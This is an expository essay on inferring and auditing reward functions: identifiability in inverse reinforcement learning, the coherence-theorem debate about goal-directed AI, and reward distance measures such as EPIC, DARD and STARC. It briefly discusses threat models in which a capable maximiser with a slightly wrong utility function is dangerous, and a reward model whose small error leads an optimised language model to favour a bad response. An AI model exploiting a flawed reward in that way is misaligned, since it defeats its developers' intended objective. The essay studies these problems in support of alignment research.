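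Changing how far ahead the robot looks works just as well. With a discount factor of 0, it again leaves the kitchen 27% of the time, even when the door works. An approaching deadline has a similar effect because the agent has less future left to consider. Cao and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments like this one, repeated two-step runs from the kitchen are enough if the observer knows that nothing after the second step matters to the robot.

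If the agent makes no mistakes, the scale stays unknown too, as in Amin and Singh's result.

Watching an agent in more environments doesn't help if its actions never affect what happens next. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. We can learn how much it prefers carrying one to not carrying one on a wet day, but however many climates we watch it in, we can't learn whether it likes rain, because it can't choose the weather.

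The two environments also have to differ enough for the observer's measurements to be useful. Suppose we know the robot's choices exactly for a discount factor of 0.5 and compare them with its choices for a second factor. If the second factor is 0, an error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds of leaving the kitchen shifts our estimate of the hall's potential, relative to the kitchen's, by 0.2. If it is 0.49, the same error shifts the estimate by 10. More data reduce the error in the log-odds but don't help with inert changes, which have no effect on behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The error measure gives less weight to changes that affect behaviour less, and none to inert changes.

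Finally, the observer has to know what the agent believes about the environment. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the robot doesn't know that the door is jammed, it will keep trying to leave 62% of the time. An observer who thinks the robot knows about the jam would conclude that it never looks ahead.

### The vase

So far, the robot's reward has depended only on its room and its action. The problem is worse when rewards also depend on what happens next. Suppose an agent has to cross a room that contains a vase. Walking is safe and earns 1. In training, running breaks the vase half the time. One possible reward function gives 4 for running when the vase survives and 0 when it breaks. Another swaps those two rewards. Running is worth 2 on average under both, so the agent runs in either case. Even the error rate of a noisy agent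 wouldn't distinguish the two reward functions.

Now suppose the agent is in a room where running breaks the vase 90% of the time. Under the first reward function, running is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the agent walks. Under the second, it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent runs. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward function would expect an agent that protects vases to smash them, or the reverse. If the agent always takes the better option, the two reward functions lead to different behaviour only when the chance of breakage is below 25% or above 75%.

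Skalse and colleagues prove that nothing about this example is special. Take any action whose outcome probabilities differ between training and the new environment, and choose any number at all as its expected reward in the new one. Some reward function fits all the behaviour in training and gives exactly that number, and we can do this for every such action at once. To make running worth 100 in the second room, for instance, we need rewards x for an intact vase and y for a broken one such that

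0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 100.

The solution is x = −120.5 and y = 124.5. Two equations like these always have a solution when the probabilities differ. The same problem affects any method that learns only from a Q-function or from something computed from one, as all the policies considered here are.

The theorem is less alarming for small changes, though, because it sets no limit on how large the rewards may be. If the chance of breakage rises from 50% to 51%, running becomes worse than walking only if an intact vase earns over 100 more than a broken one. An observer with good reason to think that all rewards lie between 0 and 4 can rule that out. In the room with 90% breakage, knowing this range doesn't help, because both reward functions stay within it.

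Asking about the outcome does help, because someone who compares a recording of the agent running past an intact vase with one of it breaking the vase will reveal which reward function is right. Watching the agent in the second room would also work here, but each environment gives only one average reward per action. If the vase could also crack, two environments would leave a range of possible rewards for the three outcomes. However, the reward may not always need to be fully identified. Rawat and Rust report that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learned reward will transfer if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even when the reward remains partly unknown.

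### Rewards defined on states and actions

One objection is that the theorem needs rewards that depend on the next state, while many researchers define rewards on states and actions only. Running then has a single reward, which must be 2, and there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues agree that their result needs rewards that depend on the next state, but add that restricting rewards to states and actions is also an assumption about the agent, and may be wrong. If the agent does care whether the vase survives, an observer who assumes otherwise will predict that it runs in the second room regardless of what happens to the vase.

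The observer could avoid this mistake by including the vase's condition in the state. Suppose the agent gets its reward just after crossing the room. If it walked, the reward is 1. If it ran, one version of the reward gives 4 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, and the other version gives the reverse. Both versions now depend only on the state, but they still produce the same behaviour in training and opposite behaviour when running usually breaks the vase. They differ by a potential shaping in which the intact vase has a potential of 4 and the broken one −4. In training, these potentials average to zero after running, so they do not affect the choice.

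Rawat and Rust make the same point about rewards on states and actions in general. In the jammed kitchen, the predicted chance that the robot pushes at the door could be anything between 0 and 100%, depending on the hall's potential.

The restriction greatly reduces the ambiguity. With 100 states and 4 actions, the theorem lets us choose all 400 expected rewards in the new environment independently, if every action's outcome probabilities have changed. With shaping, we can choose only 100 numbers, one for each state, so the observer can't be wrong about every action separately. A second environment is usually enough to remove the remaining ambiguity. I think the objection therefore refutes the claim that the inferred reward could be anything, but it doesn't make that reward safe to use elsewhere.

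Some methods try to separate the reward from the shaping as they learn. Adversarial IRL trains a network, made of a reward part and a potential part, to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. Kang shows that the reward part is correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected and training reaches an exact optimum. If the environment involves chance, the method also requires that only constant potentials have the same average next value for every action. The vase example violates this condition, because the potentials of 4 and −4 after running average to zero and the potential after walking is also zero.

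The separation can be valuable when the conditions roughly hold. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. A policy from a method without the separation failed completely, but with the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant learned to crawl in a new way.

There is less evidence from human behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. That result is for existing roads, but planners often want to know what drivers would do after a change. In theory, a toll is one of the easier changes to predict, because it adds a known cost to an action without changing the transitions. Two rewards that differ only by shaping will still differ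 only by shaping once the toll is added, so they predict the same response. Closing a road is just as easy if it only removes an option.

Real tolls and closures also shift traffic, which changes travel times on other routes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward fitted to observed trips may include the effects of congestion or of routes being unavailable to the traveller, so it may not predict the response to a toll or closure. They reviewed research up to August 2026 and found strong evidence that these methods can plan routes across large networks, but only limited evidence about actual interventions or transfer between networks.

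## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

Methods for inferring a reward assume that the agent is pursuing one. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we may learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from calling it a maximiser. Shah was answering a common argument that very capable AI systems would be dangerous. In that argument, a capable agent won't waste things it values, so it will act like an expected-utility maximiser, and a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function is a threat.

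Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's reply before disputing it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. For any policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximises.
2. So learning that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour.
3. Some behaviour isn't goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of steering towards a result.
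4. So learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us that it is goal-directed.

The first premise is easy to prove if utility can depend on the whole history of what the agent observes and does. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy at every step, and 0 to all other histories. The policy then always gets a utility of 1, which is the maximum.

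The construction must assign the 1 to the whole history. If the agent instead got 1 for each step that matched the policy, it could sometimes gain by disobeying. For example, if the policy is to twitch twice and then switch off, an agent that refused to switch off would lose one point but could earn many more by twitching afterwards. The construction also can't single out a policy that acts at random. If a robot tosses a coin to decide which arm to move, any utility function that makes this optimal also makes some policy without a coin optimal, because an average is never higher than the highest value averaged.

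Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its battery runs down unless it presses a button, and it never does. A robot that maximised its number of twitches would press the button, since pausing for a moment would allow thousands more. The robot that only twitches maximises a different utility function, which gives 1 to its actual pattern of twitches and 0 to everything else. But we can write that function down only by copying the robot's policy, so we can't use it to predict anything we couldn't already predict from the policy.

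Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, although specifying the function can rule out almost all of it. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and doesn't conclude that AI is safe. But that prediction has to be argued from facts about how people build AI systems, because the theorems of utility theory don't imply it.

### Restricting what utility can depend on

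One reply is that utility should depend on outcomes, such as whether the battery is charged, and not on actions. This excludes the copied utility function, but the twitching robot still counts as a utility maximiser, because it might want a flat battery. If someone rewires the button so that the battery charges unless the robot presses it, the robot carries on twitching and ends up with a full battery, even though pressing the button would have kept it flat.

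| What utility can depend on | Utility functions that make twitching optimal |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 1 for the robot's actual twitches, 0 for anything else |
| The battery, with the original button | any that ranks flat at least as high as charged |
| The battery, with the same utilities for both versions of the button | only those that rank flat and charged equally |

If the utility function must stay the same when the environment changes, indifference is the only explanation of an agent's behaviour that we can never rule out, because a constant utility function makes every policy optimal. We can test the claim that an agent maximises utility once we specify which outcomes count, require the agent to prefer some of them to others, and hold its utilities fixed across environments.

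Extra choices help in the same way. Suppose an agent picks coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. No utility function over drinks fits these choices, because coffee would need a higher utility than itself. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs of drinks, and two of them fit no ranking. With ten drinks there are 45 pairs, and only about one in 9.7 million possible patterns of choice fits any ranking.

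But a utility function on whole histories can fit any pattern of choices, because it can treat "coffee when the alternative was tea" and "coffee when the alternative was water" as different outcomes. Observing more environments or more choices therefore doesn't help unless the utility function must ignore some of these differences.

Deciding which differences to ignore isn't always easy. Grace mentions someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. If only the traveller's final location and bank balance count, this looks like wasting two fares. Shah saw no reason to assume in advance that an AI system would care only about snapshots of the world. Commenters replied that training supplies a reason, because developers usually grade results, and an agent that kept returning to where it started would score badly. This is a good reply, but it relies on a fact about training, as Shah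 said any such argument must.

Another restriction is simplicity. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly, while one that models the world and works out which action leads to the robot's highest-utility history would be much longer and no more accurate. Requiring a simple utility function isn't enough, because the robot's can be quite simple. The description that uses the utility function has to be shorter than a direct description of the behaviour.

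An agent that always takes the shortest route to one square of a maze can be described by its moves or by its goal. With 100 squares and four directions, listing the agent's move from each square takes about 200 bits per maze. Naming the goal takes 7 bits per maze, plus a single route-finding program that works for every maze. After enough mazes, the description with a goal is shorter.

Shah objected that this test counts too many things as goal-directed, at least if the best model means the best one available to a particular person. Many people predict their laptops best by imagining that they want something, but laptops pose no risk of taking over the world. Fernandez answered that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, so the test can count a mouse as goal-directed without implying that mice are dangerous. Another commenter doubted that the test would help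 with a proposed AI system, because anyone who could calculate the system's behaviour well enough to compare the two descriptions could check directly whether it would do anything dangerous.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour might maximise some utility function, but does not accept that we can therefore learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from its coherence. An argument can give us reason to expect some behaviours more than others without ruling any out. Coherence also depends on how well an agent's behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs, which an observer may not know.

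In Grace's example, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The bot could have wanted exactly this outcome, or it could like agreeing to offers. But if its choices come from wanting a better membership and wanting to save money, with weights that change from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

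Grace suggests that under this pressure an agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might revise them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less, so it should pursue its goals more effectively. Grace therefore thinks coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed.

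The prediction for the twitching robot depends on what causes the twitching. If two conflicting preferences pull its arm back and forth, and the robot can notice and resolve the conflict, the twitching should stop. If a random number generator drives the motor, there is no conflict to resolve. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars, one happily chatting and the other arguing about where to go. Neither car is moving, but we expect only the arguing couple to drive off once they agree.

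Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem. It may also leave odd preferences unchanged. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, but its owner might still want to change it if it pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner wouldn't have bought for $13.

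### When the agent may not be rational

Restricting the utility function doesn't help much if the agent might be bad at maximising it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is the agent's decision rule, including all its biases, and it turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if the agent follows the policy p(R).

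Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. A person who takes coffee from a drinks machine might be maximising scores of 10, 6 and 0 for coffee, tea and water, or minimising scores of −10, −6 and 0. If the coffee button breaks, both agents choose tea over an unmarked cup that scores 5 for the maximiser and −5 for the minimiser. Negating the scores and switching from maximising to minimising always cancel out, so the two agents make the same choices in every environment. Observing a second environment can often identify the reward when the decision rule is known, but it can't distinguish these two explanations. The difference matters to a waiter trying to please the person, who would bring water under the second explanation because it has the highest score.

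Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may want the product, or the advert may have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe these as two planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour.

It is tempting to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and examine three pairs that fit any policy:

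| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always follow the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for others |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for others |

Any pair that fits the policy contains enough information to compute it, and a few more lines of code then produce each pair in the table. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both parts of the intended pair takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real reward from its opposite either.

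Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the three in the table. They argue that it would have to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also cite studies in which people disagreed about what is rational, or changed their minds. If the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity might rank the intended pair equally with those three, but it still wouldn't distinguish the intended pair from its opposite.

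The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the few extra lines to be short. They also consider measures that count running time, but the first pair in the table does just as well on those because it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

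They propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A learning system could, for example, start by assuming that a person is noisily rational and then adjust the planner to fit systematic mistakes. This approach no longer relies on behaviour alone, and a wrong assumption could lead the system to a confident wrong answer.

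An observer could also look inside the agent to infer its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. If her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are bad, she wants Bob to win. Both procedures lead to the same call, but they are easy to tell apart when written out with named variables. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so an observer first has to work out what they represent.

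### Whether there are coherence theorems

The argument Shah was answering also assumes that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" to support this assumption. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem shows it to be true.

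The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain beliefs lead an agent to accept bets on which it is sure to lose, but they restrict only its beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be indifferent, or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. If the egg came with an extra dollar, an indifferent person would take the egg, while a person with a gap might still have no preference.

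Gaps do seem to make an agent exploitable. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and can trade both for a later choice between the album and the egg alone. Its preferences allow it to make the trade and then choose the egg, losing a dollar for nothing.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg and the dollar, it must then take the album rather than the egg alone. The rule would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred the egg alone to the album. In that case it would also prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so both later options would be worse than what it had. An agent that could foresee this would have kept the egg and the dollar.

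This doesn't contradict Shah's claim that every policy maximises some utility function. The agent may choose either the egg or the album if it has never been offered anything else, but it must choose the album after turning down the egg and the dollar. A utility function on whole histories can represent the agent's choices, although none on the prizes alone can represent those preferences.

Shah replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and gave a short proof that an agent can avoid paying to trade its way back to where it started only if its preferences contain no cycles. Shah noted that the proof assumes the agent has a price for every possible swap, which already rules out gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but said it shows only that agents with cyclic preferences risk pursuing dominated strategies, not that every agent that doesn't maximise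 expected utility does. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

A harsher critic, commenting on Thornley's essay, said its title was "just straightforwardly wrong" and completeness was "quite reasonable". The critic challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't seem very dumb. One suggestion in reply was a system that takes a default option whenever a situation is unlike those it was trained on. Thornley also thinks incomplete preferences could be useful for building agents that don't prefer either way whether someone presses their shutdown button.

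Some critics argue that agents with gaps in their preferences miss opportunities even if nobody can exploit them. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. We can think of it as two subagents, each with a veto. Suppose one trade would leave the first subagent 3 better off and the second 1 worse off, and another trade would do the reverse. Each subagent vetoes the trade that would leave it worse off, although accepting both trades would leave each 2 better off. This problem seems to come from considering trades one at a time. An agent that considered the two trades together could accept them without filling its gaps. Thornley's argument therefore seems right about what the theorems prove, though training or competition might still favour complete preferences.

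### Whether utilities describe anything inside the agent

Grace's argument and the search for the right planner both assume that agents have preferences or rewards apart from their behaviour. Philosophers disagree about this. Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts two views. *Constructivists* take preferences as basic and treat probabilities as a convenient way to summarise them, while *realists* think that degrees of belief exist in their own right and help to cause preferences. The same question arises for utilities.

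Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory also fits a theory in which its beliefs don't obey the laws of probability. In Elliott's version of the example, we replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. To value an option, we multiply each outcome's utility by its new number, subtract that utility, and add up the results. If coffee has utility 10, tea 6 and water 0, a cup that is equally likely to hold coffee or water is worth (5.5 × 10 − 10) + 0 = 45, and a sure tea is worth 10 × 6 − 6 = 54. These are nine times the usual values of 5 and 6, so the agent's choices don't change.

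Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that even a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly needn't describe what is in the agent's mind. We could represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his actions, unchanged. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and desires, because it derives them from his preferences.

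A constructivist could answer that this story makes no sense, because utility is whatever the theorem derives from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply with a dilemma. If the constructivist's claim is about people's actual desires, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If the claim is only a definition, nobody can fail to maximise utility in that sense, so the advice to maximise it is empty.

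Zynda thinks that only what all the representations share is real, which leaves the ranking of an agent's beliefs by confidence but not their strength. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. People decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain the hesitation.

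Elliott proposes a middle position, in which beliefs on the 9p + 1 scale are the same beliefs in different units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But on his view, an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance the delivery van has come still differs from one that thinks the chance is 80% and cares less about its drink on delivery days, even though they make the same choices. A constructivist sees no real difference between these two agents, because their choices are the same.

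The disagreement matters in practice when someone can edit the agent. Suppose one user of a drinks machine stores scores of 10 for coffee, 6 for tea and 0 for a third drink, and takes the drink with the highest score. Another stores −10, −6 and 0 for the same drinks and takes the lowest. Both choose coffee. Adding 5 to tea's score raises it to 11 for the first user, who switches to tea, and to −1 for the second, who stays with coffee. A constructivist can count the response to an edit as one more piece of behaviour, but nobody could have predicted it from a record of the drinks they chose before the edit.

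## Comparing and inferring reward functions in an audit

Sometimes an auditor can read the reward function itself. Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot says that its training reward was 1 for staying in the kitchen, 3 for staying in the hall and 0 for moving, with a discount factor of 0.5. The auditor finds different numbers in the training code. They could be an equivalent way of writing the stated reward, or they could specify a different objective.

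The simplest check is to subtract one set of numbers from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Here are three rewards the auditor might find, with that distance from the stated reward and another called EPIC:

| Reward in use | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Plain distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward, with a potential of 4 in the hall | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 4.9 | 0 |
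| Stated reward, but 1.9 for staying in the hall | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Reward built from the new Ψ | 2 | 9 | −4 | −11 | 15.9 | 0.45 |

The plain distance puts the first two rows in the wrong order. The first reward differs from the stated one only by potential shaping, so it ranks every policy the same way. The second is much closer by this distance, but it makes the robot stay in the kitchen, which now returns 2 against 1.9 for the hall. *STARC* gives two extreme cases. Multiplying a reward by a million puts it far from the original without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

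The auditor could instead train an agent on the reward in use and watch how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that bad behaviour might come from the training rather than the reward, and that good behaviour might not last if the environment changes.

### Cancelling shaping and scale

EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares the two functions without training anything. The auditor first puts each reward into a canonical form:

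C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, A and S′ are independent random draws from distributions of states and actions that the auditor chooses. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s, and therefore their average, by 1. The formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.

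For the robot, let both rooms be equally likely in every draw. Under the stated reward, the average is 0.5 for steps from the kitchen, 1.5 for steps from the hall and 1 overall. Staying in the kitchen therefore becomes

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

In the order of the table, the four canonical rewards are 0.25, −0.25, 1.75 and −1.75. The shaped reward in the first row has the same four.

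The auditor then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so scale doesn't affect the distance either. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The canonical form of the third reward is −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Its correlation with the stated reward is 0.6, which gives a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45.

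EPIC separates the third reward from the stated one, even though both have the same best policy, because it ignores what is possible in any particular environment. If the robot could never stay in the hall, the stated reward would keep it in the kitchen and the third reward would send it back and forth. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid with a cliff, where two rewards at a distance of 0.27 have the same best route if every move works. If the agent can slip, the best route under one of them keeps away from the edge.

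They also tested whether the distance predicts how well an agent performs after training on a learned reward. In a simulated maze, training on the true reward gave an average return of −5.2. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward gave −5.5 and −5.6, while two from adversarial IRL, at 0.57 and 0.78, gave −27 and −31. In a second maze with the wall in a different place, the close rewards still did far better than the distant ones.

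The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions the auditor samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from an agent moving at random and almost zero on an expert's transitions, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage got a return of −30.

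Scoring recorded episodes with two reward functions and correlating the totals can make equivalent functions look different when the episodes start in different states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two distributions over trajectories only if they have the same distribution of starting states. When Gleave and colleagues correlated totals from episodes with random starts, they measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

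### From distance to lost return

A distance of 0.10 means little until the auditor knows how much return it could cost. The return an agent loses by following the wrong reward is its *regret*. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the best policy for one reward when another is the true one is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if the best policies make some transitions much more often than they appear in the auditor's sample. The bound holds in any environment that the sample covers well enough, but it can be very loose. In the table's second row, the robot stays in the kitchen and gets 2 instead of 3, so its regret is 1. The bound is at least 20, although no policy could lose more than 3.

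The bound also scales with the size of the reward, which can be much larger than the loss from a wrong choice. For example, if the unmarked cup gives 1,000 for coffee and −990 for water, and tea gives 6, the cup is worth 5 on average. Choosing it over tea loses 1 on average, but the size of the reward is in the hundreds.

*STARC* fixes this by using the environment's transition probabilities. Its canonical form cancels S′-redistribution as well as shaping, for example by replacing each reward with

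E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The auditor divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two rewards. *STARC* proves two bounds, both relative to the range between the best and worst returns under the true reward:

- If a switch from one policy to another doesn't lower the return under the reward in use, its cost under the true reward is at most U × range × distance.
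- Some switch of this kind costs at least L × range × distance.

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment. If only the first bound held, a distance could be large for two rewards that rank policies identically. When both hold, the worst-case loss is small exactly when the distance is small, and any two distances that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors.

For the robot, the range is 3. With the second reward in the table, the worst such switch lowers the true return by 1.1, or 37% of the range. With the third, it lowers the true return by 2.67, or 89%. Under the third reward, moving forever scores as high as a policy that goes to the hall two thirds of the time and otherwise stays in the kitchen, though the true returns are 0 and 2.67. An agent that found the best policy would lose nothing, but one that was still learning could lose up to 89% of the range.

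Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. *STARC* gets a lower bound by fixing the environment, so the distance an auditor measures can change when the environment does. The earlier vase example had two rewards for running past a vase, one that gives 4 if the vase survives and one that gives 4 if it breaks. The STARC distance between them is zero if running breaks the vase half the time, but the largest possible if running breaks it 90% of the time.

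DARD, or Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, is a compromise between the two. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) observed that EPIC's averages include impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward gives these steps arbitrary values because nothing in its training data resembled them. DARD instead draws the next states from a model of the environment. With a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from labels led to a return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to 33. On data from random actions, EPIC put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based one), while DARD correctly put it further away (0.064 against 0.050). But DARD's gap of 0.014 gives little indication of how much worse the preference-based reward was.

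Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because noise dominates the comparison. *STARC* adds that DARD has no proven regret bound and that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a STARC distance that measures size the same way.

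In larger environments, the auditor has to estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflates the estimate. In *STARC*'s own test with a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but an auditor with only one pair to compare could easily have mistaken 0.90 for a real difference.

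### Small errors that optimisation magnifies

Reward models usually come with a simpler measure of quality, their average error on held-out data, which can be tiny even when the regret is large. Suppose a language model's responses to some prompt should all score 0, except for one that should score −2 and appears once in a thousand samples. A reward model that scores this response 8 and all the others correctly has an average error of 0.01. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy for this reward model gives the bad response 75% of the time.

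The error was small because it was averaged over the old policy's responses. It is 7.5 when averaged over the new policy's responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that ordinary prediction error is the wrong measure for a reward that will be optimised under a KL penalty.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data, a reward model fitted to the old responses becomes an inconsistent estimate for the new policy, meaning that more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it. Refitting the model every few updates, with more weight on responses that have become more likely under the new policy, improved results on summarisation and chat, though reweighting can't help with responses that are missing from the data.

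### Rewriting a reward to make it readable

A distance between two rewards is a single number, so it doesn't show the auditor where they differ. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) make a learned reward easier to read by replacing it with an equivalent one. They search over potentials for the shaped version that scores best on a measure of simplicity, then plot it. One measure favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

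In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, the reward was disguised with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. A search over potentials recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy after the search. If no potential can remove the noise, the learned reward isn't just a shaped version of the true one.

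The danger is in treating the simplest version as the agent's real motive. If we measure simplicity by adding up the absolute values of the rewards, as one of Jenner and Gleave's measures does, the robot's stated reward has three equally simple versions:

| Potentials (kitchen, hall) | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall | Leave hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
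| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Each version has two non-zero numbers, whose absolute values add up to 4. All three versions rank policies in the same order, but a reader might conclude from the first that the robot likes to keep still, from the second that it is reluctant to leave the kitchen, and from the third that it hates leaving the hall. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several versions, which should make this mistake less likely. They also warn that the version shown on the screen might not train the same agent as the one in the code.

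### Inferring a reward from a language model's responses

Outside auditors rarely get to see a reward model. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats inferring the reward as a partial identification problem, in which the auditor looks for a distribution over plausible rewards.

Several recent methods start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from a model before RLHF and one from the model after it. If training reached the best policy, the ratio between the two models' probabilities determines the reward up to scale and an offset for each prompt, as in DPO. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers the reward from samples alone. It mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original and trains a network to pick out the trained model's response. The network's scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher, and models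 trained on those scores won about half their comparisons with the audited model.

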